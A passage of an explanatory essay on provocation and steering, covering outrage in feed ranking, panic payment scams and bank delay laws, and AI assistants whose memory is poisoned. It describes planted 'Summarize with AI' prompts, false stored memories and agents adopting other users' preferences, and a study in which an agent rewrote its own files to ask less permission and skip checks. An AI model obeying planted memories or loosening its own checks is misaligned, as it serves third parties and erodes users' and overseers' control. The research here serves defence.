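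Likes and shares can also teach users to express outrage. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to detect moral outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. When a person's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares, that person expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. Observations like these can't establish cause, so the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants repeatedly chose whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one. In the first experiment, the outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more and more often.

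Brady and colleagues measured what people posted rather than what they felt, so some of their users may have been performing anger for an audience. Performed anger would still serve the third party, because a user who has learned that outrage earns likes will reply to the next provocation whether or not it still upsets them. That user may also begin provoking others.

### Longer experiments and null results

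Several large experiments have found that changing the feed has little or no effect on how people feel about their political opponents. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed others less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization.

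In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the ranking on or off did not significantly change hostility between supporters of the two parties. But people who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more and shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. People who moved the other way did not shift back.

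The longest test ran for six months around the 2024 election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, each applied to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

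One alternative moved constructive posts up and had no significant effect on hostility. Another also moved insults and moral outrage down, and it reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects was not significant, so these results don't establish that outrage in the feed increases hostility.

All these effects are small, which limits how much harm anyone can attribute to ranking, but the estimates may be too low. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, and their experiment left publishers and politicians with the same incentives as before. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, the Polish party might go back to posting more good news.

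### Do feeds just show people what they like?

People may see angry posts because they have a lasting taste for them, not because anyone has steered the feed. Good evidence supports part of this explanation. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, though researchers had earlier suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall. When the researchers reranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, attacks on the reader's political opponents remained about as common, which suggests that many users like those attacks and are willing to say so.

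For political tweets as a whole, though, engagement ranking did worse than date order at showing people what they said they wanted. This fits better with people responding to posts they would rather not have seen, as the farmer does, than with a system that only reflects settled tastes.

A user's lasting tastes may also have started with the feed. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, and a later observer would have counted those follows as the users' own choice. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities. If so, a third party could change what a user clicks on this week without changing which political party the user supports.

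Milli and colleagues asked people about each tweet straight after showing it, when they may still have been angry. Their answers therefore can't distinguish a provoked shift from a lasting taste. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same posts a day later, when they had calmed down.

### Ranking by what users say they want

If clicks are a poor guide to what readers want, the platform could ask them. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then picking the ten highest-scoring tweets from the 20 or so each person had rated. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than one ranked by engagement.

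It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. This feed would spare the farmer the insult but still show him his own side's insults about the party that wrote it. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, most of that problem went away. Both versions had only 20 tweets to choose from, so it is hard to tell how either would work on a real platform, which has many civil posts from the other side.

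Platforms also get far fewer survey answers than clicks, and provocation can affect those answers too. If the survey appears just after the farmer has read the insult, he may well ask for more posts attacking the party. He would answer more calmly the next morning, but by then he may barely remember the post.

### Giving less weight to anger

Setting the weight of the angry reaction to zero was easy for Facebook and corrected an obvious mistake, since an angry click had never meant that the user wanted more. But it doesn't stop the attack in the farmer's case. With anger at zero, "love" at two and comments still at 30, the insult scores 1.51 and the holiday photo 0.68. His expected angry comment is enough to put the insult first. The weight on comments would have to fall below about nine before the photo ranked first, and that would also push down the friendly conversations that Facebook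 had changed the ranking to encourage.

A platform can go further and demote posts that make people angry. Facebook introduced a mechanism for this in April 2019, though the documents don't show what it achieved. Demotion can fail when a post's score is very high. A typical post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion, and a post with that score stayed at the top even after Facebook's usual penalty of halving it.

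If enough angry clicks demote a post, a third party such as a campaign can also push down a rival's posts by organising its supporters to click the angry face on them. This wouldn't work if angry clicks had a weight of zero.

The larger harm is to people who are angry for good reason. Suppose residents post test results showing that a factory has poisoned their water. Their neighbours rightly click the angry face, and a system that demotes posts for drawing anger hides the results from the people who most need them. One Facebook employee similarly argued that posts that cause anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Outrage also helps people organise and, as *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* argues, shows others what a person is committed to.

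Software that detects outrage doesn't solve this, because it recognises the tone of a post but can't check whether the factory did what the post says. The version of Stray and colleagues' ranking that moved outraged posts down also increased people's general trust in others, and users didn't report a significantly worse experience. But users who never saw a justified complaint couldn't report in a survey that they had missed it.

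Facebook's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that making conversations more civil was "paternalistic", according to Social Media Today's *Has Facebook made use more divided*. This objection is stronger against demoting posts than against giving anger a weight of zero. Demotion overrides what some users want to read, while a zero weight only stops the system from treating anger as a request for more. The residents' post can still spread through likes, shares and comments.

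Platforms may resist either measure if they expect it to reduce activity. Zuckerberg was willing to test a smaller boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but not to launch it if it noticeably reduced interactions. But the losses may be small or nonexistent. Across Stray and colleagues' five rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X.

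### Letting users reset the feed

A reset button deletes what the system has inferred about the user. It helps users who notice that months of arguments have filled their feed with posts that provoke more of them, without suppressing anyone's posts. Unlike a penalty on systems that shift their users' preferences, it depends on the user noticing the problem, which is hard for someone who has been provoked.

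Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that a reset would have to change more than the ranking. Their participants kept following the activist accounts they had found through the ranked feed, even after switching to the chronological one. A reset that doesn't change the list of followed accounts would therefore leave much of the old feed in place, along with anything an AI assistant had stored from the same posts. But clearing the list would also remove friends and local news.

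Resetting the feed also makes the user easier to steer for a while. Suppose the system gives equal weight to everything the user has done. If the record already holds 1,000 other responses, 20 angry comments in one evening make up about 2 per cent of the total. If the user has just reset the feed and the record holds only 20 other responses, the same comments make up half.

Letting the user delete their history from a chosen period would avoid this. The farmer could erase what the feed learned on Tuesday evening, when he spent two hours arguing about parasites, and keep what it had learned in the years before. But he would have to remember to do it on Wednesday, and he would also erase what the feed had learned from anything he enjoyed that evening.

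## Payments: panic scams and the use of delay

A bank customer who sends her savings to a thief can't undo the mistake the way the farmer could erase a bad evening from his feed's history. Criminals frighten people into making payments every day, and two governments have responded with laws that slow the payments down. Payment fraud shows how provocation can cost people money, although a bank carries out the order rather than an AI that adapts to its user.

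### How the scam works

Suppose a man phones a woman and says he works in her bank's fraud department. He knows her name and some of her recent purchases. He tells her that thieves are emptying her account and that she has ten minutes to move £9,000 to a "safe account". Terrified, she opens her banking app, passes the fingerprint check and sends the money to an account he controls. In another version, she hears an AI-generated copy of her son's voice begging for money after a car crash.

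The "safe account" story is a standard script, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles figures from British banks. Criminals often research the victim first, using data from breaches and earlier scams. They also use AI to make impersonations more convincing, though the figures don't show how many cases involve a cloned voice.

When a scammer frightens a customer into making a payment, the industry calls it authorised fraud because the customer gave the order. In unauthorised fraud, someone else makes the payment. In 2025, losses from criminals breaking into people's phone, internet and mobile banking fell by 27 per cent to £104.4 million, while losses from authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent to £576.4 million, in 248,070 cases. Voice recognition has helped to keep impostors out of telephone banking, but it would not stop a frightened customer's payment,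 because the voice is the customer's own.

Most authorised fraud doesn't depend on panic. Seven in ten cases are purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive. In the scams closest to the woman's case, criminals pose as police, bank staff, other organisations or the victim's chief executive. Victims lost £98 million to these scams, or 17 per cent of the total. Criminals posing as police and bank staff alone took £55.5 million in 6,016 cases, about £9,200 a case.

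### How far a bank resembles an adaptive AI

A bank follows its customer's orders but, unlike a preference-adaptive AI, doesn't infer new preferences from them. It sends the £9,000, but it doesn't conclude that the woman now likes to keep her savings elsewhere, so it doesn't send next month's salary there too. Payment fraud is therefore evidence of the losses that follow when someone is provoked into giving an order and an agent obeys it, but not of what happens when the agent also learns from the order.

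Banks' monitoring software compares payment orders with how a customer normally pays and flags unusual ones, whereas a preference-adaptive AI would use an unusual order to update its model of the customer. Patient criminals can get around the banks' monitoring. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect.

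A delay can help the woman in two ways. Her fear may fade, and because her order rests on a lie, someone may have time to tell her that the account isn't safe. The fraud figures don't show how much each effect contributes. Only the fading of emotion would help the passenger who wants to tailgate, so success against scams doesn't prove that delay would work as well against pure provocation.

### Britain's power to hold a payment

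Most British bank transfers arrive almost at once, and the money is hard to recover. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that the receiving banks had returned only 16 per cent of the value of victims' claims. ("APP" stands for authorised push payment, the type of transfer these scams use.)

A British bank must normally deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* have let it take longer under these conditions:

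- **Trigger:** the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order followed fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order.
- **Purpose:** the bank needs the time to contact the payer, or someone else relevant, and decide whether to pay.
- **Maximum delay:** the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order, or sooner if it has finished its enquiries.
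- **Override:** the regulations don't let the payer end the delay by insisting. The bank must tell her about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from her, unless telling her would be unlawful.

If the woman gives her order on a Friday, the bank has until the end of Monday to find grounds for suspicion and until the end of Thursday to decide. The financial regulator expects the suspicion to have an objective factual basis, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA updates payments and e-money Approach Document*.

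According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, a Treasury minister said when the government published the draft law that it would give banks and police time to "break the fraudster's spell". But if the woman still believes the caller on Thursday evening, the bank can't use this power to delay the payment any longer.

### Singapore's restriction orders

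Since 1 July 2025, a Singapore law has let police restrict the bank accounts of people who deny they are being scammed despite evidence to the contrary (Chua, *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S’pore*, 2025). Scams in Singapore cost S$385.6 million in the first half of 2024 (The Star, *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection*, 2025).

A police officer can issue a restriction order if they reasonably believe that a person will transfer money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them. Rahmat Lim's *Protection from Scams Bill introduced to empower Police to issue restriction orders* adds that the order is a last resort, for when attempts to convince the person have failed, and that police may consider what relatives tell them. The law also covers people about to withdraw cash for a scammer or draw on credit. By default, the order goes to seven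 major retail banks, so the victim can't switch from one to another.

An order lasts 30 days. Police can extend it up to five times, by up to 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. They can also cancel it early or let the victim withdraw money for living costs and medical bills. The victim can't lift the order but can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act*, the order stays in force during the appeal.

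These orders bind only banks, but scammers also take cryptocurrency. Singapore's police separately work with cryptocurrency firms to trace payments and find victims. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Joint Operation By Police And Digital Payment Token Service Providers* (2026), one such operation found more than 355 victims and prevented potential losses of over S$8.94 million, or about S$25,000 per victim.

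Both laws require someone to suspect a scam. In October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks added an automatic cooling-off rule. If digital payments within a day would take out more than half the money in an account holding at least S$50,000, the bank rejects them or holds them for 24 hours. The rule applies even if nobody has noticed that the customer is panicking, but a scammer who knows about it can ask for 49 per cent today and the rest later.

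Neither law covers provocation without a scam. Suppose a man has saved money for his son's education, and his brother truthfully tells him that the son has been mocking him. The furious father transfers the savings to his brother. He may regret it within a day, but there was no fraud or dishonesty, so the bank has no legal ground to use its power to delay the payment.

### Whether warnings and delays stop victims

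No known evaluation isolates the effect of either law. Britain's delay power took effect in the same month as a rule that makes banks refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams over the main transfer system averaged 21 per cent less in the following year than in 2023. It attributed at least part of the fall to the refund rule and didn't assess the delay power.

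The two rules probably reinforce each other, because a bank that has to refund the victim has more reason to hold the payment. Victims got back 88 per cent of the money covered by the refund rule between October 2024 and March 2026 (PSR, 2026).

UK Finance's longer series gives some idea of what the delay power can't explain:

| Year | Cases of fake police or bank staff | Losses to fake police or bank staff | Losses to investment scams |
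|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 21,177 | £90.9m | £109.4m |
| 2021 | 29,406 | £137.3m | £171.7m |
| 2022 | 16,948 | £109.8m | £114.1m |
| 2023 | 10,594 | £78.9m | £107.8m |
| 2024 | 7,789 | £67.9m | £158.1m |
| 2025 | 6,016 | £55.5m | £221.5m |

Cases of criminals posing as police or bank staff fell by 80 per cent between 2021 and 2025, but more than nine tenths of that fall came before 2025, the first full year of the delay power. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused the fall. That is plausible, because a warning that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account" contradicts the caller's story. Criminals may also have moved on to other scams. Warnings do less against investment scams, where UK Finance says people who trust the payee are likely to pay anyway.

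None of these figures shows how many people see a warning and stop. The PSR reports that banks rejected 3 per cent of claims because the customer took too little care, but more customers than that may have ignored a warning. Banks can refuse a refund on this ground only if the customer was grossly negligent, which takes much more than ignoring a warning.

Better evidence comes from bank branches, where staff can make an emergency call to the police if they think a criminal has targeted a customer. Staff made 12,034 of these calls in 2025, and UK Finance estimates that they saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 a call. In one case, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 and returned to the branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside, and the police arrested them there. Questions on a phone screen would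 have been much less likely to reveal that the roofers were nearby.

Scammers prepare victims for such interventions. Some pose as police and recruit the victim for an undercover investigation into fraud at the branch, which gives her a reason to distrust the staff, who are the people likely to warn her. A caller can also stay on the line and tell her to say the money is for a new kitchen. If the bank notifies her of a delay, he can present it as proof that the thieves have accomplices inside the bank. A delay of several days makes the scam harder, because he has to keep her frightened, or at least convinced, between calls.

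### Holding up genuine payments

Nobody knows how often British banks delay genuine payments. Frontier Economics asked, but the banks gave no comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another held more payments at first but later resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays.

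Even a small obstacle can stop people from completing a payment. When one bank began requiring a card reader for some first-time payments to shops, the share of customers who completed them fell by about ten percentage points, according to one industry participant. Many of those who gave up were presumably making genuine purchases.

Suppose a hold prevents half of the scams it catches, each of which would have cost £9,200, and causes each genuine customer £50 of trouble. Holding payments is worthwhile as long as the bank holds no more than 92 genuine payments for every scam it catches. But some delays cost far more than £50. Banks told Frontier Economics that holds on business payments can disrupt payrolls, supply chains and property sales. If a late payment makes a house sale fall through and costs the buyer £5,000, that loss exceeds the £4,600 expected saving from catching one scam.

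### AI agents with permission to pay

An AI shopping agent may need to pay when its user isn't there, so the user has to approve some payments in advance. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as first published in September 2025, a user who is present approves the exact basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, signs a mandate with conditions like a price limit and a time.

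Britain has a simpler form of advance approval called a variable recurring payment, in which a customer agrees once to a series of payments within set limits. Open Banking (2026), the body behind Britain's system for letting other firms start bank payments, reports less fraud on these than on single payments. But customers have mostly used them to move money between their own accounts, where a thief has little to gain, so the figures are weak evidence about agents that pay strangers.

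A panicked user can widen what an agent is allowed to do if the agent needs only her signature. Suppose the woman's agent may spend £200 a day at shops she has chosen. The caller persuades her to raise the limit to £2,000 and add the "safe account" as a payee. Her signature is genuine, so the agent pays out £9,000 over the next five days, after the call has ended and while she believes her savings are safe. Under the old limit, the same sum would have taken 45 days. No documented case is known, so the example is inferred from what scammers already get people to do.

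The bank could still hold each of the agent's payments, since the British time limits start again with every order. But it may have less reason to suspect them. One firm told Frontier Economics that it found payments started through other companies harder to protect than its own, because it couldn't see some of the main signs of risk. The bank might see even fewer of these signs when an agent pays, since an agent doesn't hesitate over a payment or take a phone call while making one.

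A preference-adaptive agent adds another danger. Suppose it asks for confirmation only when a payment looks unusual, and learns what is usual from the payments its user confirms. If the frightened woman confirms three transfers to the "safe account", she may widen the agent's authority without signing anything new, and it may send the fourth without asking.

Designers could let users lower a payment limit immediately but make them wait a day before a higher limit or a new payee takes effect. The agent should also wait a day before counting the confirmations the woman gives during the call towards what it treats as usual. Like the car's minimum gap, the waiting period works only if she can't switch it off immediately.

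This delay would inconvenience a genuine customer less than a bank's hold, because she can still pay directly. If her son has really crashed his car and needs £3,000 for a hospital abroad, she can send it from her banking app while the agent's limit stays at £200. A scammer can also tell her to use the app, but the bank can still question a payment made there, which it might not have done if the agent had made it.

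## Assistants with memory: telling a change of mind from a planted one

A payment agent that learns what is usual from its user's confirmations has a simple kind of memory. Many AI assistants have a fuller kind, keeping written notes about the user, such as "prefers morning meetings", and consulting them for months. A third party can therefore steer an assistant by planting a false note instead of provoking the user. This is called memory poisoning. Researchers have built defences that try to tell a planted preference from a real change of mind. A provoked wish gets past most of these defences because it is a real change of mind, though perhaps a brief one.

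### How an assistant remembers a preference

Suppose a novelist has an assistant that handles her email and calendar. After each conversation, a language model extracts anything that seems to show what she wants. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about real users. About half recorded something psychological, such as a desire, a belief or an emotion, and emotions and perceptions made up only 20 per cent of that half. Storing few emotions gives only limited protection against provocation, because people word an angry order as a desire or an intention, and the assistant may keep the novelist's request without any record that she was furious when she made it.

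The assistant then stores the preference. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that most systems record what a user said or did without noting how strong the evidence is, where the preference applies or whether it still holds. Their system stores each preference as a record with a claim, its evidence, its scope and its status. An order for oat milk might have the scope "this delivery only". If the user asks the assistant to stop using a preference for spicy food, the status of that preference becomes "retracted".

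When the novelist makes a request, the assistant searches its notes for relevant ones and can miss them. In an example from *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems compared had stored the objection, but only one showed it to the assistant when the assistant next had to decide whether to contact the user.

Assistants also revise remembered preferences unreliably. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested whether they stop using short-term preferences that have expired. The best system scored 79.9 per cent but still used the outdated preference 25.7 per cent of the time. Some changes are hard to notice because the user never announces them. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests cases where an event in the user's life implies a new preference before the user states it.

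### Attacks that come closer to the user

The crudest attacks write directly to the assistant's memory. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one asked the visitor's assistant for a summary but also told it to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals, and their fields included health and finance. The researchers counted attempts, not successes, and Microsoft says several of the behaviours people had reported in its own assistant no longer occur.

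Planted text can also do damage without containing any instruction. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), false statements made up 1.2 per cent of an assistant's stored memories and cut its accuracy on a standard test from 85 to 30 per cent. Software that screens for malicious commands could not catch these statements because they contained none. In the same study, ranking memories partly by how trustworthy their source was helped in some conditions, but in one test it was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence.

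An attacker may not need to write anything false. Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Is it my preference?*, had AI agents read one another's posts on a simulated social network. Some posts described what another agent's user preferred, and every post had a correct label of its source. The agents' memory systems still tended to record these preferences as their own users'. Across five memory systems and six language models, the agents then chose the attacker's tool for 92.37 per cent of requests on average. In a harder test, they chose it and gave it sensitive information, such as a phone number, 69.57 per cent of the time.

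A correct label helps little if the memory system misreads it. Bu and colleagues had three of the systems state whose preference each entry recorded. One wrongly named its own user for 92.4 per cent of entries, and the other two did so for every entry. When a note named the right person, the attack worked less than 10 per cent of the time.

A planted claim is even harder to detect when the user pastes it in. The novelist might copy a passage from an article into a conversation without noticing that one sentence reads like a preference of her own. The assistant would record the text as coming from her, although someone else wrote it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested a filter that accepts new preferences only through the user's own channel. The filter let through 4.8 per cent of attacks hidden in outside content, but 43.6 per cent of those the user pasted in.

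A third party can provoke a user without planting any text. Suppose a rival publisher forwards the novelist a genuine email in which her editor calls her new book dull. Furious, she tells the assistant never to send him another draft and to turn down all his meetings. She gives these orders herself and means them. On Friday the assistant declines a meeting at which the editor was going to offer her a contract, and the rival makes an offer instead. No documented case of this kind is known.

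### How CAPTURE decides what to store

CAPTURE, Hossain and colleagues' system from September 2026, is one of the most careful attempts to separate planted preferences from real ones. They describe a user who has always wanted detailed technical explanations. Then a sentence appears saying that the user now wants short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking after a long answer. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence.

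CAPTURE turns each new statement into a record of what it claims, how widely and for how long it applies, how confident the system is, and where it came from. A trained component called the gate then picks one of six actions: keep the old preference, add the new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace the old one with the new one, quarantine the new claim, or ask the user.

Stored preferences go into one of three layers, which fade at different speeds. The confidence in a preference is

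c₀ × σ(h) × exp(−γ(t − t₀)).

Here c₀ is the confidence when the system stored the preference, and t − t₀ is the number of days since something last confirmed it. The daily decay rate, γ, depends on the layer. The factor σ(h) lies between 0 and 1, and a neural network calculates it from the history so far. Leaving that factor aside, the layers fade like this:

| Layer | What it holds | Decay rate per day | Left after 1 day | Left after 9 days | Time to halve |
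|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Values that change over months | 0.01 | 99% | 91% | 69 days |
| Contextual | Preferences tied to a project or subject | 0.1 | 90% | 41% | 7 days |
| Transient | Goals for the current session | 0.5 | 61% | 1% | 1.4 days |

Hossain and colleagues chose these rates by trial on separate data and then fixed them. When they let the rates be learned instead, all three drifted towards 0.08, and the system followed fewer genuine changes. At that rate, a passing goal and a lifelong value would both halve in about nine days.

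Overwriting a stable preference takes two confident statements from the user in separate sessions, or three in the same session.

CAPTURE quarantines claims that the gate flags as doubtful. It stores a quarantined claim but can't use it in any response, and it removes the claim if nothing confirms it within 14 days. Fifty-eight per cent of the poisoning attempts that CAPTURE blocked ended this way.

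CAPTURE asks the user a clarifying question when the gate's probabilities are spread too evenly over the six actions, with a threshold set to keep this to at most once in every twelve interactions. It also keeps the safety limit on responses outside the memory, so no stored preference can loosen it. Without this limit, the success rate of attacks on safety rose from 8 to 23 per cent.

### The limit on simple checks

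An obvious alternative to all this machinery is a simple rule about time and source. For example, an assistant could accept a change only if it comes from the user and the old preference hasn't been confirmed for a while. Hossain and colleagues proved that every such rule has a minimum error rate:

FUR(d) + RRL(d) ≥ 1 − δφ

- **d** is the rule that decides whether to accept a claim that contradicts a stored preference.
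- **FUR(d)** is the share of planted claims that the rule accepts.
- **RRL(d)** is the share of genuine changes that it rejects.
- **φ** is all the information the rule may use, namely how long ago something last confirmed the old preference and which channel the new claim came through.
- **δφ** measures how different planted and genuine claims look, judged only by φ, when the attacker imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they never overlap.

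The bound applies to whichever permitted attacker is worst for the rule. If that attacker can imitate genuine changes perfectly, δφ is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 1. The total is exactly 1 for a rule that accepts everything, because it accepts every planted claim, and for a rule that rejects everything, because it rejects every genuine change.

The proof starts from the sum of the two error rates, which equals 1 minus the gap between how often the rule accepts genuine claims and how often it accepts planted ones. Since the rule uses only φ, that gap can't be larger than the total variation distance between the two kinds of claim in φ. This distance is the largest difference between their chances of producing any given set of observations.

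Hossain and colleagues paired 480 episodes containing a planted claim with 480 similar ones containing a genuine change. The measured distance for these attacks was 0.335, so the error rates of any rule using only time and source had to add up to at least 0.665. The filter that trusts only the user's channel accepted 20.8 per cent of planted claims and rejected 45.6 per cent of genuine changes, adding up to almost exactly that minimum.

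A rule that uses the whole history can do better because it can account for, say, whether the user has switched back and forth before. For the same attacks, the distance based on the full history was at least 0.614, so in principle the errors could add up to 0.386 or less.

### How well CAPTURE worked

Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark, D-PREFGUARD, of 2,400 simulated episodes, each 12 to 20 turns long. Some users never change their preferences, while others change suddenly, gradually, repeatedly or only in certain settings. Other episodes contain sarcasm and typos, planted claims, or conflicts between what a user wants and what is safe. The main results come from 480 episodes that the team kept back for testing:

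| Method | Poisoning success | Genuine changes followed | False alarms stored as preferences | Poisoning success, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | not tested |
| Replace any preference that a new claim contradicts | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 37.2% |
| Accept only the user's own channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Neural network with the same training labels, but no layers | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 27.9% |
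| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE did best on false alarms, such as jokes and typos, and on ordinary poisoning. Only the method that favours recent statements followed more of the genuine changes than CAPTURE did. The comparison with the plain neural network suggests that most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples, and a smaller part from CAPTURE's layers and the way it tracks time.

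The adaptive attacker had a copy of CAPTURE's published weights and could tailor each claim to get past it, which raised the success rate from 11.5 to 24.7 per cent. The filter on the user's channel then let through slightly less, at 22.1 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant. CAPTURE's remaining advantage was that it followed more genuine changes. Twelve outside testers who had not seen the system wrote 240 attacks, and 18.3 per cent succeeded.

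Pasted claims accounted for about half of the ordinary attacks that succeeded against CAPTURE. Another 21 per cent repeated a small shift over many turns, which is hard to distinguish from a person gradually changing their mind.

The team also recruited 40 people, who each had four to six sessions with a neutral assistant over two to three weeks. The researchers then replayed those conversations to each memory system and inserted six attacks per person, which the participants never saw. Poisoning succeeded 12 per cent of the time against CAPTURE and 15 per cent against the channel filter, with wide margins of error. Participants rated CAPTURE's responses at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the method that replaces any contradicted preference.

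On HorizonBench, which contains changing preferences but no attacks, CAPTURE revised its beliefs correctly 78 per cent of the time. The method that favours recent statements did so 79 per cent of the time, and the channel filter only 57 per cent. An assistant that distrusts everything except its user's own words will miss many real changes in preference.

### Why a provoked wish gets through

CAPTURE defines a change as legitimate if the user's intended preference has really changed and the user says so or confirms it later. The novelist's order meets that test, so the benchmark would count it as an error if CAPTURE refused. Hossain and colleagues also assume that an attacker cannot impersonate the user or corrupt the answer to a clarifying question. The rival publisher doesn't need to impersonate the novelist, but the anger he provoked does affect her answer.

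CAPTURE has no evidence that the wish isn't hers, so the important question is how long it will last. If the order is stored in the transient layer, it will nearly fade within a week. In the stable layer, it will take more than two months to lose half its confidence. CAPTURE chooses the layer partly by whether the user words the statement as permanent or temporary, which it classified correctly 79 per cent of the time in tests. Angry people often say "never" and "always", so their wording may well lead CAPTURE to choose the wrong layer.

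The protection for stable preferences is also weaker than it looks, because three confident statements in one session are enough to overwrite such a preference, and a furious novelist could make three in ten minutes. A designer worried about provocation would require the statements to come from separate sessions, preferably on different days.

When CAPTURE ranks notes for retrieval, it gives similarity to the current request a weight of 0.55 and decayed confidence only 0.20. A note about declining the editor's meetings will closely match his next invitation, so the assistant may retrieve it long after its confidence has decayed to almost nothing.

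Hossain and colleagues' bound gives a rough idea of how hard provoked wishes are to detect. The proof works for any two kinds of claim, so we can substitute provoked changes for planted ones and endorsed changes for genuine ones. Both come through the user's own channel, so their source doesn't distinguish them. If provoked changes also contradict old and recently confirmed preferences in the same proportions as endorsed ones, δφ is 0 and a rule based on time and source does no better than chance. The full history might help, though nobody has measured by how much. It could show, for example, that the order came a minute after an insulting email, or that the novelist had withdrawn similar orders before.

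Clarifying questions have a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues show that asking beats every rule that never asks, provided κ + ε is smaller than the best such rule's average error, where κ is the cost of asking and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. Their simulated users gave the wrong answer 8 per cent of the time. But a furious user will say yes whether her change of mind is genuine or planted, so the assistant can't use her answer to tell which it is. Asking her the next morning would be much more informative, but it would only help if the assistant hadn't already declined the meeting.

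Quarantine comes closest to testing whether a wish will last, since a quarantined claim disappears unless something confirms it. But CAPTURE learned to quarantine claims of doubtful origin, and the novelist would object if her assistant ignored her for two weeks. The assistant could instead obey her order for now, holding back the draft and asking the editor to postpone, while waiting to record it as a lasting preference. How long it waits depends on the limits set on how fast the AI adapts. Even if the grudge lasts, it may not be something the assistant should act on.

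At the end of each session in the study with 40 people, participants labelled every preference the system had extracted as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. If the researchers had asked again a week later, they could have counted how many of the "genuine" preferences had lasted and compared those expressed in anger with the rest.

### Permissions that widen without an attacker

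An assistant's memory can become dangerous even when nobody is trying to steer it. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its notes and instructions in files it can edit. They ran 70 simulated everyday conversations, each 24 turns long, using four language models. They also made 280 versions that each contained one planted instruction.

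After each conversation, the researchers checked whether the agent's edits to its own files had made it less likely to ask permission, more ready to use powerful tools, or more likely to skip checks. They rated the severity of each kind of change from 0 to 3. They then averaged the three ratings for each file, multiplied the average by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the file's importance, and added up the scores for all the files. The worst possible edit to a single core file would score 9.

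| Model | Everyday conversation | Highest-scoring planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.52 | 4.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.66 | 7.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.90 | 4.96 |

Everyday conversations did almost as much damage to the agent's files as the planted instructions did. The agent would take a request that made sense in one situation and write it down as a general rule. Conversations based on real chats scored lower but still produced risky edits with every model. The scores measure only what the agent wrote in its files, not whether it went on to do anything harmful. Seven people also reviewed 40 of the edits. The scoring had flagged most of the edits they considered risky, but it had also rated many minor ones too high.

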